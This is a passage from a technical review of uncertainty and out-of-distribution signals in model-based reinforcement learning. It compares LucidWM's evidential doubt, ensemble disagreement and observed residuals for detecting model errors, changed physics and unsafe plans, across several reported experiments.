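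The bias can also be pessimistic. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) compared imagined and real rewards for a driving agent, giving the model the same actions the agent had taken on the road. The average reward error rose from 0.855 at the first step to 3.698 at the fifth, and the model predicted large penalties, such as those for collisions, too often. Training on such rollouts would make an agent too cautious, rather than too optimistic as Berger and colleagues' agents would be.

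### LucidWM: counting the evidence behind a prediction

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* cites these results and proposes a different signal. Its system, LucidWM, changes how the world model is trained so that each prediction comes with an estimate of how much experience supports it. This requires no ensemble.

The method applies to models whose random part consists of categories. DreamerV3 has 32 such variables with 32 possible classes each. Normally the network produces a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities and mixes in 1% of a uniform distribution, so that no class is ever impossible. LucidWM converts each score into a non-negative amount of evidence instead. If S is the total evidence and W is a constant, usually 2, then the doubt is

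$$u=\frac{W}{W+S}$$

and the prediction for each of K classes is

$$p_i=(1-u)\frac{e_i}{S}+\frac{u}{K}$$

where e_i is the evidence for class i. With no evidence, the doubt is 1 and the prediction is uniform.

For example, an agent might try an action eight times in some state, with three possible classes of outcome occurring 6, 2 and 0 times. If the evidence equals these counts, S is 8, the doubt is 2/10 = 0.2, and the predicted probabilities are 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. DreamerV3's fixed 1% is equivalent to a doubt of 0.01 everywhere, or 198 units of evidence for every transition, including those the agent has never tried.

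A network doesn't keep counts, and ordinary training can't make it do so. In this example, evidence totals of 8, 18 and 198 can all produce the same prediction, so a loss that scores only the prediction can't distinguish them. LucidWM adds a penalty on evidence. Fitting the agent's data still requires some evidence, but where there are no data the penalty should lower the total and raise the doubt. The paper proves that this works when each state–action pair has its own separate parameters. A pair the agent has never tried then gets a doubt of 1, and the doubt for the pair in the example settles at about 0.24. Real networks share parameters between pairs, so the experiments have to show that the penalty works for them too.

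The same analysis shows that if all classes really are equally likely, the best fit needs no evidence, so the doubt stays at 1 however often the agent has seen the transition. Doubt therefore reflects both lack of experience and randomness in the environment, and a gate based on it may reject a model that gives the correct probabilities for a random event.

In LucidWM, new images can only lower the doubt, because the model replaces the RSSM's usual correction with a sum of the evidence from the image and the evidence from the prediction. Suppose the prediction has 10 units of evidence for one class and the image has 10 for another. Each alone gives a doubt of 0.17, but together they give 0.09, even though they contradict each other. The doubt can still rise later if a surprising observation leaves the agent in a situation where the model has little evidence.

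### Trust that does not recover

To deal with drift, LucidWM turns doubt into trust and multiplies trust along the rollout. The trust in a step is

$$\tau=\frac{1-\bar u}{0.99}$$

where ū is the average doubt over the categorical variables. The division makes trust equal to 1 at the minimum doubt of 0.01. If the first imagined step has a trust of 0.9 and the second 0.5, the rollout has 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 left. If every later step looks perfectly familiar, with a trust of 1, the total remains 0.45. Disagreement in Berger and colleagues' experiment returned to normal at this point, while the product keeps a record of the doubtful step.

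The paper also considers propagating uncertainty through the latent state, using a standard rule for chaining uncertain beliefs. On a trained cheetah model, the rule gave the same uncertainty at step 15 as at step 1, because each new step almost erased the contribution of earlier steps.

Trust then changes the target from which the policy and critic learn. Dreamer's usual target blends returns of different lengths. At every step it keeps a share λ = 0.95 of the imagined future and takes the rest from the critic v. LucidWM multiplies that share by the trust, which gives a new share k:

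$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\big[k\,R_{t+1}+(1-k)\,v(s_{t+1})\big],\qquad k=\lambda\,\tau_{t+1}$$

With full trust, 90% of the weight goes to returns that continue beyond the second step. Trusts of 0.9 and 0.5 reduce that share to 41% and raise the weight on the return that switches to the critic right after the second step from 5% to 45%. The agent therefore falls back on the critic's estimate, as it does with STEVE's variance weights, but here every reward after the starting state is imagined.

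The critic is a weaker fallback than it sounds because it also learns mainly in imagination. The paper proves that the critic's updates converge to the same values as in standard Dreamer, which are the policy's values in the imagined model. Changing the trust affects how fast the critic converges. If the model predicts running rewards for a fallen cheetah, a fully trained critic will include those rewards in its values, and shifting weight to the critic won't remove them.

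According to a second result, reducing the trust at a step tightens the paper's error bound only if the model's average error per step beyond that step is larger than (1 − γ) times the critic's error. If γ is 0.99 and the critic is off by up to 10, the model's average error must exceed 0.1 per step.

Trust also declines in ordinary rollouts. In one cheetah run, the one-step doubt was still 0.093 after 180,000 steps of experience. At that level, trust falls to about 0.27 after fifteen imagined steps, so LucidWM learns from shorter returns almost everywhere, and some of its benefit could come from the shorter returns alone. Gupta and Lee (2026) raise the same problem for their own method in *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Their method also hands DreamerV3's imagined return to the critic early, based on a rough measure of how far the rollout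 has moved from familiar latent states. They note that this shifts reliance to the critic without removing error, and that a fair test needs a control with a fixed, shorter horizon.

### Detection on four world models

*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* tests the doubt signal on four world models: DreamerV3; R2-Dreamer, which does not reconstruct images; and EMERALD and OC-STORM, which use transformers. It compares the signal with seventeen other scores in two tests, each using eleven of them. The scores include the entropy of the prediction, distances from the training data and several kinds of ensemble.

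For the first test, the agents trained in a first-person maze with one room sealed off. The experimenters then opened the room, whose walls look like those in the rest of the maze, and scored how well each signal distinguished frames of the new room from familiar frames. The table gives AUROC, averaged over five runs.

| World model | LucidWM's doubt | Ensemble of five predictors | Best of all the other scores |
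|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.75 |

On the two recurrent models, the ensemble did worse than chance because its members disagreed less in the new room than in the old maze. An ensemble of three complete DreamerV3 models did even worse, scoring 0.21. Reversing that score would give 0.79, but a designer would need to know in advance that it was backwards, and the same reversal would ruin a good detector on EMERALD. In ten further walks through the door with DreamerV3, the doubt signal raised an alarm on eight and the three-model ensemble on none.

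The second test replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and divided each score by its original value, so a ratio of 1 means no change. LucidWM's doubt score had the largest ratio in all 16 combinations of model and task. On DreamerV3, its ratio was between 1.30 and 2.33, while the five-predictor ensemble's was between 0.91 and 1.04. The ensemble had higher ratios on some other models, reaching 4.18 for OC-STORM on the walker task, where doubt reached 5.62.

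These ratios are harder to interpret than AUROC. A score that moved from 10.0 to 10.3 would have a ratio of only 1.03, but would still separate the two cases perfectly if it normally varied by 0.01. The test shows that doubt responds strongly to nonsense actions, but it is weaker evidence that the other scores could not detect them.

Neither test reproduces the situation in *Biased Dreams*. In a related experiment, 48 rollouts with random actions moved well outside the region of visited states, and by the end doubt was above its alarm level in about nine out of ten. An attractor, by contrast, pulls a rollout back into that region, where the doubt at each step should be low again and only the multiplied trust can preserve the warning.

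In a filtering experiment, the model imagined 15 steps from real starting states. The experimenters discarded the worst-scoring 20% of steps and measured how much the average error of the rest fell. Later steps usually have larger errors, so a step counter did as well as trust when steps from all depths were ranked together. The experimenters therefore also ranked steps only against others at the same depth, where the counter gives every step the same score. Over ten runs on four tasks, filtering by multiplied trust then reduced the average error by 11.0%, compared with 6.8% for the current step's doubt and 3.6% for entropy. Including doubt from earlier steps, as multiplied trust does, helped modestly, but the experiment did not include an ensemble for comparison.

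#### Twenty falls

In another test, the doubt signal raised an alarm before each of 20 consecutive falls by the simulated cheetah, a median of four steps ahead. The entropy of the same predictions raised none. The hit rate is good, but consecutive falls by one agent are not independent trials, and a useful detector must also raise few alarms when no fall follows. The warning is also short, and the test did not check whether the cheetah could still recover at that point.

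### A dead end, and what one case can show

The best-known figure from the paper comes from a navigation experiment. After an agent had learned a maze, the experimenters repainted the far half of a dead end without moving any walls. They then ran the agent twice with the same network weights and random seed. In the first run, it followed only its policy. In the second, a rule overrode the policy whenever uncertainty stayed above the alarm threshold for three frames. The agent then turned around and resumed following its policy.

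The runs were identical until step 24, when the veto fired. With the veto, the agent turned, left the dead end and reached its goal at step 190. Without it, the agent circled in the dead end until step 262 and reached the goal at step 362. Entropy crossed its alarm level for only one frame, so the same rule based on entropy would never have fired.

This shows that an alarm from a world model can interrupt a failing policy and save time. A single pair of runs can't give the average saving, and several features of the case favour the veto. The room was a dead end, so leaving it early was right whatever the reason. If the goal had been in the repainted half, the same alarm would have turned the agent away from it. The new paint changed only how the maze looked, so what the world model had learned about where each movement leads was still correct. A control that turned the agent around after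 a fixed time in any room might have worked as well.

Across this map and the one with the opened room, 143 of 145 vetoes fired inside a changed room. The vetoes were therefore well targeted, but that doesn't mean turning around was the better action each time.

A larger experiment measured the average benefit of acting on trust. In Crafter, a survival game with a randomly generated world, a LucidWM agent imagined eight futures of 15 steps before every move and took the first action of the best one. Multiplying the imagined rewards by trust changed its choice on 43% of steps. Both versions of the agent scored the same futures from the same model, so the comparison isolates the effect of trust. Over 50 random seeds of 1,000 steps each, using trust reduced deaths by 7%, from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps, and raised the median life from 236 steps to 253. The reduction in deaths was much smaller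 than the navigation case would suggest.

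## Changed physics: how well detectors notice

A floor can become slippery without looking different. Changed physics affects ensemble disagreement only indirectly, by taking the robot into unfamiliar states, but it should affect the observed residual directly. Researchers have measured how well these signals detect changed physics, mostly for agents that receive positions and speeds as numbers, and more recently for a world model that uses camera images.

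### Benchmarks for state-based agents

In these benchmarks, researchers fit a detector to recordings of a trained policy's normal behaviour, then run the policy again and change the simulator partway through the episode.

Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built such a test from seven standard tasks, including CartPole and several simulated robots. Four of their eight faults corrupt the sensors. The other four change the physics: wind from the left, wind from the right, different gravity, and an altered body, such as a longer pole or a weaker motor. They kept the changes mild because a fault that makes a robot fall over at once is trivial to detect. In the robot tasks, gravity rises from 9.8 to at most 10.5 m/s². Their best detector uses five recurrent networks that predict the next observation from earlier ones. Each network draws eight samples, and the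 score is the average distance from the samples to what the agent then observes. The score is therefore an observed residual, although it comes from an ensemble.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEDM, the nearest-draw residual described in the first section. Its five networks each use the agent's state and action to draw 200 possible next states, for a total of 1,000 draws. The researchers changed the robot's mass, applied a constant force to one body part, or altered the policy's actions before the robot carried them out. Minor changes were about 1% in size and severe ones up to 100%.

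Later benchmarks made the test harder. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) changed the pattern of a disturbance without changing its size. The policies learned to cope with random disturbances to the robot's state. At some point in the test, each disturbance began to resemble an earlier one, so the robot might be pushed the same way many times in a row. In the LunarLander benchmark of Mittag and colleagues, the lander's state changes more than it should at each step. The extra change begins suddenly, builds up gradually, or happens only when the main engine fires.

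The table gives results for the observed residual on changes to the physics.

| Benchmark | AUROC | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| Danesh and Fern | 0.78–0.87 | 3–7 steps |
| Haider and colleagues, severe changes | 0.85–0.96 | Not measured |
| Haider and colleagues, minor changes | 0.47–0.58 | Not measured |
| Nasvytis and colleagues, patterned disturbances | 0.50–0.66 | 33–125 steps on CartPole, 189–201 on a robot arm with episodes of about 200 steps |
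| Mittag and colleagues | 0.64–0.93 | 297–334 steps out of a possible 334 |

The rows cover different tasks and sizes of change, so a higher AUROC in one row does not mean a better detector. Within the first benchmark, changed physics was harder to detect than sensor faults. Averaged over four kinds of prediction model, AUROC on each task ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 for sensor faults and from 0.77 to 0.83 for changed physics.

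The poor results on minor changes matter little because those changes reduced the policy's return by 1% at most. The severe changes reduced it by 15% on the half-cheetah and 9% on Pusher, a task with a robot arm, but by only 2% on CartPole, where the policy could largely correct for them. PEDM still scored 0.96 on CartPole, so a gate that switched controllers at each alarm there would often have replaced a policy that was still working well.

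### One ensemble, two scores

PEDM's networks can also produce a score that doesn't require observing the outcome. Haider and colleagues computed the variance of all 1,000 draws and compared it with the residual from the same models.

| AUROC | CartPole | Half-cheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the predictions | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Observed residual | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

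This comparison is fairly clean because only the score differs. However, the variance combines the spread between the networks with the noise that each network predicts, so a measure of disagreement alone might do somewhat better or worse. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes after a change, which keeps the variance low.

The half-cheetah and Pusher results also show that such a score can sometimes detect changed physics. A heavier cheetah may run in a posture absent from the recordings, and the networks' predictions for that posture can then disagree. On CartPole, the policy kept the pole near its usual position despite the change, which would explain why the variance detected the change no better than chance.

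The LunarLander benchmark tests disagreement as a separate detector, but its published scores are averages over nine faults, five of which alter only the recorded observations. They therefore do not show how well disagreement detected changed physics. However, the residual had the highest AUROC of all eight detectors on each of the three changes to the dynamics, so disagreement cannot have beaten it on any of them.

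### High AUROC, late alarms

A gate needs an alarm as well as a good ranking, and the detection delays are much less encouraging than the AUROC figures. Nasvytis and colleagues turned PEDM into an alarm by adding up how far its scores exceeded their normal average, aiming for a false alarm in 1% of normal episodes. On CartPole, the alarm detected each of Haider's severe changes within three steps on average. On Reacher, where a robot arm reaches for a target, the detector had an AUROC of 0.98 for a strong external force, but its average detection time was about 200 steps, the length of the episode. The scores were reliably higher after the change but almost never high enough to set off the alarm.

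The same thing happened in LunarLander, where the residual had an AUROC of 0.93 but took an average of 297 steps to raise an alarm when the fault multiplied the lander's motion by 2.2. Mittag and colleagues had set the alarm threshold at the highest score seen on held-out normal data. Collecting more normal data tends to raise this threshold, because a larger sample is more likely to include an extreme score.

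Haider and colleagues had already noticed this problem. They compared thresholds by F1, which is high only when a detector catches most of the changed steps and most of its alarms are correct. On CartPole, setting the threshold at the highest normal score gave an F1 of 0.92, while setting it at the average normal score gave 0.62. On the half-cheetah, whose episodes are five times as long, the highest score gave 0.60 and the average gave 0.83. Neither rule is safe to adopt without testing, and a designer can't run that test without foreseeing the change.

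In LunarLander, disagreement raised an alarm after 132 steps on average across all nine faults, compared with 272 for the residual. But this gap may come entirely from the thresholds, because disagreement only had to exceed a high percentile of its normal scores, while the residual had to exceed its maximum. In a fairer comparison, with both thresholds set to catch 95% of the steps after a fault, disagreement wrongly flagged 64% of the clean steps and the residual 38%.

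Danesh and Fern's detector had much shorter delays on their benchmark, three to seven steps, but it also raised alarms on 7% to 16% of normal steps. If false alarms came independently on 10% of steps, one would occur by chance about every ten steps on average. Danesh and Fern consider these rates far too high for practical use.

### Using more than one step

PEDM misses the patterned disturbances in the Nasvytis benchmark because each one looks like the robot's usual random noise, and only their sequence is unusual. The paper's own detector, DEXTER, calculates statistics such as autocorrelation over the last ten states and checks whether they are typical. On CartPole it scored between 0.73 and 0.88 when the disturbances affected the physics, but on Reacher it scored between 0.51 and 0.70. PEDM was better at detecting large, sudden changes, and Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using both detectors.

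Averaging the residual over time is a simpler remedy. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, tested fifteen detectors in six environments with a mixture of sensor, actuator and dynamics faults. One, ACTI-Forward, uses a single network to predict the next state. It measures how improbable the real next state was, compares this with the normal value for that time step, and averages the result over the last 20 steps. Without the comparison, a large residual might only mean that this part of the task is always hard to predict.

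The researchers set out to show that adding a second network, which predicts backwards in time, helps. The two-network version had the highest AUROC, at 0.958, but was not significantly better than ACTI-Forward, which detected faults sooner. The researchers recommend ACTI-Forward, the simpler version. In tests of the two-network version at medium severity, lengthening the average from one step to 20 raised AUROC by 0.040, more than any other component did.

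The two-network version also beat PEDM, which needs five networks and took 130 times as long to score each step. Detecting changes from the residual therefore does not require an ensemble, although an ensemble can improve the predictions. In Danesh and Fern's benchmark, five networks had an AUROC 3 to 8 percentage points higher than one, averaged over all kinds of fault.

### A slippery floor in DINO-WM

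The benchmarks above give the detector an exact description of the robot. A camera-based model has to extract this information from images, and evidence of a change may not reach the models. Khan and Šiljak tested this with DINO-WM, a world model for planning robot movements. A large pretrained network, which is kept fixed, converts each camera image into features. A smaller network, the predictor, learns to predict the features of the next image from the last three images and the robot's actions. It outputs a single prediction with no variance, so they trained three predictors on different random samples of the data and used the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty score.

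The task was Push-T, in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a flat surface. Khan and Šiljak wanted to know whether disagreement tracks physical errors, which are the ones that matter for planning, as well as errors in the features. They trained a small extra network, called a probe, to estimate the block's position from the features. The physical error is the distance in pixels between the probe's estimate from the predicted features and the block's true position in the simulator. For scale, the limbs of the T are 30 pixels thick.

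If the floor changes while a planner is imagining a rollout, the model's input stays the same, so the disagreement can't change. Khan and Šiljak therefore had the models predict one step at a time from the last three real images. This gives disagreement the best chance of revealing the change, because those images may contain evidence of it.

For each kind of change, they ran 200 pairs of rollouts with the same starting state and the same actions, and changed the conditions partway through one rollout in each pair. The table gives the ratio between the two, so 1 means the change had no effect.

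| Change | Physical error | Observed residual | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| Friction between pusher and block raised from 0 to 2 | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |
| Sudden 80-pixel shove, at the step where it happens | 11.2 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting, same physics | 1.04 | – | 1.13 |

On the slippery floor, the block kept sliding after the pusher had left it. The models' errors nearly tripled, while their disagreement fell by almost a quarter. With a threshold that flagged 5% of unchanged rollouts, disagreement flagged only 2% of those on the slippery floor. A gate based on it would have trusted the models slightly more after the change than before. The new lighting, which left the physics alone, raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did. (Its physical error ratio of 1.04 comes from the probe misreading the relit images.)

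The 1.00 in the third row is not a failure, because no model could have predicted the shove. But two steps later, when the displaced block was in the models' input, disagreement was 0.74 and flagged 3% of rollouts. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the residual flagged 85% as soon as the shove happened. A fifth change, which made the pusher respond sluggishly, had no clear effect on the errors or on either signal.

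### What the disagreement did track

Disagreement was informative under normal conditions. Across 9,400 one-step predictions, its rank correlation with physical error was 0.56, and it identified the worst quarter of predictions with an AUROC of 0.80. Disagreement also rose when the block moved further, with a correlation of 0.57. Fast movement is harder to predict, but disagreement still had a correlation of 0.41 with error after Khan and Šiljak held movement constant.

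This link with movement could have distorted the comparisons between conditions, since friction also affects how far the block travels. In a separate test of several friction levels, disagreement fell as friction rose, but most of the fall disappeared when the researchers compared steps with similar movement, so they discount that test. On the slippery floor, the block moved about twice as far, which should have raised disagreement. Instead, disagreement fell, and it did so in all five groups when the researchers sorted the steps by distance moved.

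Even under normal conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and error fell from 0.56 at the first step of an imagined rollout to 0.22 by step 15. A planner scores imagined rollouts, and a gate that shortens them relies on the signal at later steps. The decline is hidden when the steps are pooled, because error and disagreement both grow with time. Over the whole rollout, a step counter ranks the errors as well as disagreement does.

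### Swapping the history

The evidence of a slippery floor might have been missing from the image features, or the predictors might have failed to use it. To check the features, Khan and Šiljak trained a small classifier to distinguish three consecutive images taken after the change from the matching images in the same rollout without the change. Its AUROC was 0.77 for the slippery floor and 1.00 for the lighting, so the features contained some evidence of both. They did not rule out that the classifier relied on where the block ended up rather than how it moved. The features contained less evidence of the friction change and the sluggish pusher, with AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.62, so the image network may be part of the problem for those changes.

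They then changed the images that the predictors received. The current image and the actions stayed real, but the two earlier images came in three versions:

- the real ones, in which the block moved by a median of 46 pixels on the slippery floor;
- copies of the current image, which removed all sign of movement;
- images from the same moment of a different rollout.

Removing the block's movement made almost no difference to the predictions. The three predictors' errors in the features rose by 2% to 3%, and the fully trained predictor released with DINO-WM did 2.5% better without the movement. If the predictors used the movement, their errors should have risen more, especially on the slippery floor, where a sliding block's next position depends on its speed.

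Images from another rollout had much larger effects, raising prediction errors by 6% to 65%, depending on the predictor and the floor, and disagreement by about a quarter. The predictors therefore used the earlier images, but mainly for their content and hardly at all for how the block had moved between them.

The training data may explain this. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher is pushing it, so the current image and the next action are nearly enough to predict what happens next. The friction was also the same in every training episode, so a predictor could fit the data perfectly without learning that friction can vary.

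### Why varied members might not help

Khan and Šiljak conclude that models must register the effects of changed dynamics before they can disagree about them. If the information the predictors use is identical on both floors, each predictor makes the same prediction on both, so their disagreement is also the same, regardless of how many members the ensemble has or how differently they were initialised. The residual can still differ, because it also depends on what happened next.

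For example, suppose three successive images show a block at 60, 80 and 100 pixels, with nothing touching it. On the normal floor it would stop at 100, but on the slippery floor it slides on to 120. Three predictors that look only at the block's current position might predict 99, 100 and 101. They differ by at most 2 pixels, but the next observation shows that they are all wrong by about 20, and adding thirty more predictors of the same kind would not change this.

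The argument has two gaps. It explains why disagreement would fail to rise on the slippery floor, but not why it fell. It also applies only if none of the ensemble's members use movement. A block sliding with nothing touching it should almost never appear in the training data, so it would be an unfamiliar input to a predictor that did use movement, and ensembles are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs. If some members used movement and others didn't, they might disagree on these steps. Different random starting weights are unlikely to produce such a mixture, but different architectures or image encoders might. Khan and Šiljak don't expect greater variety to solve the problem, but they propose testing it.

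Their preferred remedy is a predictor that infers the current dynamics from recent experience. They cite rapid motor adaptation, a method for legged robots that estimates properties such as friction and payload from about half a second of states and actions. Training DINO-WM on floors with varied friction would probably fix this failure too, but the designer has to know what to vary, and training still doesn't push a predictor to learn about anything that stayed constant. Until such adaptive predictors exist, their advice is to base trust on measured quantities such as the residual, as the error-aware safety filter does.

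### How far the Push-T result extends

The most important limitation is the ensemble, whose three members were each trained for about 5% as many steps as the released predictor and had more than twice its error on held-out data. Khan and Šiljak argue that undertraining would raise or lower disagreement in both halves of each pair, so the ratios should be largely unaffected. That is reasonable if the effect is uniform, but the shares of rollouts flagged depend on the absolute level of disagreement and could change. The released predictor reproduced the history result, but as a single model it has no disagreement to measure, so the drop to 0.77 depends entirely on the three weaker members.

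The probe is also imprecise. In the one-step tests, it misplaced the block by a median of 4.8 pixels even when given features of a real image, while the models' median error was only 7.9 pixels. Correcting for this raised the slippery floor's effect on physical error from a factor of 2.79 to 3.04, so measurement error probably did not create the result. A different disagreement score, the largest distance between any two ensemble members, ranked the rollouts almost identically.

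The experiment covers one task and one world model, in a simulator with no randomness. On a real robot, sensor noise and irregular surfaces would raise the residual even when the physics had not changed, making the residual a less clear signal of changed physics.

### Models in which disagreement stays informative

Evidence from other camera-based and latent models is more favourable to disagreement, although it concerns unfamiliar inputs. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tested several world models on the simulated cheetah. One group, PreJEPA, closely resembles DINO-WM and consists of five predictors that share the same kind of fixed image network. The predictors' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with their errors in predicting image features when the actions came from a trained policy, but 0.03 when the actions were random.

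Two other models did not show this collapse. TD-MPC2 learns a compressed state by predicting rewards and values, and LeWorldModel learns one from video alone. Vakalis tested both on familiar and less familiar starting situations and actions, and disagreement had a rank correlation with error of 0.78 for TD-MPC2 and 0.42 for LeWorldModel. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data had helped slightly with PreJEPA, but the same formula lowered the correlations for these two models to 0.76 and 0.39. How well disagreement works, and whether this correction helps, therefore depends on the model.

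The cheetah's physics never changed, so these results do not contradict the Push-T experiment. For PreJEPA, they also measure error in the models' own features, which can be a poor guide to what happens to the robot. Vakalis tested three LeWorldModel checkpoints by comparing the predicted and real effects of small changes to the cheetah's actions. Over five steps, the predicted change in the features as a whole pointed in nearly the right direction, but the predicted effect on the cheetah's speed, which the task rewards, was less accurate than assuming that the actions had no effect. The PreJEPA predictors did not fail this badly, though their predicted effects were much too weak. In Push-T, too, disagreement ranked errors in the features far better than errors in the block's position, so a score that does well on feature errors may still miss plans that leave the block in the wrong place.

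## Bad plans that model disagreement does not explain

A planner can choose a harmful plan even when its world model predicts the outcome correctly. The score it uses to compare plans may leave out the harm or include a critic's estimate that is far too high. Even a perfect detector of dynamics errors would not catch either problem.

### Unpredictable places and dangerous places

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested disagreement as a safety signal on a simulated robot that crosses a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed obstacles and four moving ones. The robot's lidar measures distances in 32 directions but does not show how the obstacles are moving. At every step, a planner simulates 50 sequences of ten actions and picks the one with the lowest cost:

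$$C=d_{\text{goal}}+0.01\sum_t\lVert a_t\rVert^2+\lambda R$$

Here d_goal is the distance to the goal at the end of the plan, the second term discourages large actions, and λ is the weight on a risk term R. Wang first used disagreement as R, much as MOPO penalizes uncertainty in its rewards, and then tried three replacements:

- a collision predictor, a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps to estimate the chance that the next step ends in a collision;
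- the smallest lidar distance along the plan, assuming that obstacles stay where they are now;
- the number of steps before the plan comes within 0.4 metres of an obstacle.

The table shows how often the robot crashed in 200 episodes. Every setting used the same obstacle layouts. The AUROC measures how well each signal identifies collisions.

| Risk term | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
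| Disagreement | 26% | 30% | 34% | 0.60 |
| Collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% | 0.97 |
| Smallest lidar distance | 26% | 4% | 1% | 1.00 |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% | – |

Disagreement did badly because most hard-to-predict places are not where the robot crashes. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones, whose paths are easy to predict once the lidar has detected them. Disagreement was highest in open areas with little training data, where a wrong prediction does no harm.

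Suppose one plan crosses open floor with a disagreement of 0.4, and another goes through a narrow gap between two obstacles with a disagreement of 0.1. With λ = 5, the penalties are 2.0 and 0.5, so the planner chooses the gap even if that plan ends a metre further from the goal. It would make the same choice with a perfect measure of prediction error if the model really is less accurate on the open floor.

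The cost function contributes to this result. With λ = 0, it doesn't account for obstacles, so disagreement alone had to penalize collisions. UNISafe avoids this problem by treating predicted failure and high uncertainty as separate reasons to intervene. A fairer test would add disagreement to a planner that already stays away from obstacles.

The rise from 26% to 34% is also less certain than the improvements. There were 68 collisions instead of 52, and if the two sets of episodes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Wang reports a paired test only for disagreement against the collision predictor, where the difference is clear. It is therefore safer to conclude that the penalty did not help than that it caused more collisions.

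Two of the AUROC figures need careful interpretation. The lidar score's 1.00 is almost guaranteed because a collision is defined as the robot coming too close to an obstacle. The predictor's 0.97 is harder to explain because Wang describes its inputs as the robot's own position, heading, speeds and action, while the obstacles are in new random places in every episode.

This is a workshop paper with one main simulator and an ensemble of only three networks. The 26% baseline matches none of the collision rates in its comparison of four world models (12%, 14%, 18% and 38%). Wang limits the claim to partly observed tasks with sharp boundaries between safe and unsafe, and says that uncertainty penalties work better when the agent observes everything and the dynamics are smooth. Wang advises checking any risk signal against recorded failures before using it, and rejecting it if its AUROC is below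 0.65. Disagreement would have failed that check, but a designer needs examples of failure to run it.

### Errors that leave the choice of plan unchanged

In Wang's comparison of world models, the most accurate model had half the prediction error of the least accurate, but the planner earned about the same reward with either. A planner only needs to rank its candidates correctly. If three plans have true penalties of 3, 5 and 8, a model that adds 4 to each has a large error, but the planner still picks the best plan. A model that is off by only 1.5 can put the first plan at 4.5 and the second at 3.5, and the planner then picks the wrong one.

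*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested this directly in a small grid where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve state variables matter for the task, and the others describe things like colours and moving distractors. The total errors of two models differed by 1%, but the agent succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other, because the first model's added errors were only in the irrelevant variables. Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant variables. The researchers knew which variables mattered because they had built the task. Their attempt to estimate relevance from a learned model gave a negative result, so a gate can't yet rely on this measure.

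A less accurate world model can lead to better plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three trained copies of LeWorldModel on a navigation task, and the copy with the largest one-step error was by far the best at reaching distant goals. The paper suggests that the more accurate copies led the planner to commit to near-maximal actions.

### Good plans that the search misses

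A planner may also fail because it never tries a good plan. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a chain of states where one of ten actions moves forward and the other nine lead to a dead end. Only the end of the chain gives a reward. The planner has a perfect model and a perfect critic, and it samples 1,000 random sequences of n actions. Its chance of finding at least one that stays on the chain is

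$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{10^{n}}\Big)^{1000}$$

The planner's chance of success is 63% for three steps and one in ten million for ten. An agent that simply took the action with the highest value would succeed every time. Practical planners reduce the problem by looking only a few steps ahead and by including actions that a policy proposes.

*Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many real failures come from the search, using DINO-WM and two related models on Push-T and two navigation tasks. These models process actions in blocks of five, but the standard planner draws the five actions independently, so they partly cancel out. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.45, so the planner rarely tries a sustained push.

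Yin and colleagues drew one action per block and repeated it five times, without changing the model, the cost function or the number of rollouts. Failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. At least 55% of the original failures were therefore avoidable with the same model, or 38% at the lower confidence limit. Some of these may have involved bad predictions, because a planner can fail by choosing an unfamiliar plan that the model scores too highly. A gate might catch those failures, but distrusting the model would not have helped where the search missed a good plan.

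### A critic that overrates the plan

Chang and colleagues' main experiments concern the critic. They compared TD-MPC2, which plans three steps ahead, with MR.Q, a model-free algorithm that trains a similar model only to help its networks represent states and actions. They then gave MR.Q the same planner. MR.Q's model had the smaller prediction error on 13 of 17 tasks, yet planning lowered MR.Q's return on 16 of the 17. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, the return fell from 6,039 to 169. Planning helped TD-MPC2 on 12 of the 17 tasks. Each model's error is measured in its own latent space, so the errors are only roughly comparable, but nothing here suggests that MR.Q's model was worse.

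Both planners score a plan by adding three predicted rewards to the critic's estimate for the last imagined state:

$$V=\sum_{t=0}^{2}\gamma^{t}\hat r_t+\gamma^{3}\hat Q\big(\hat s_3,\pi(\hat s_3)\big)$$

If every step earns a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the three imagined steps contribute about 3 to the plan's score and the critic contributes about 97. A gate based on dynamics disagreement checks the imagined steps but not the critic's estimate.

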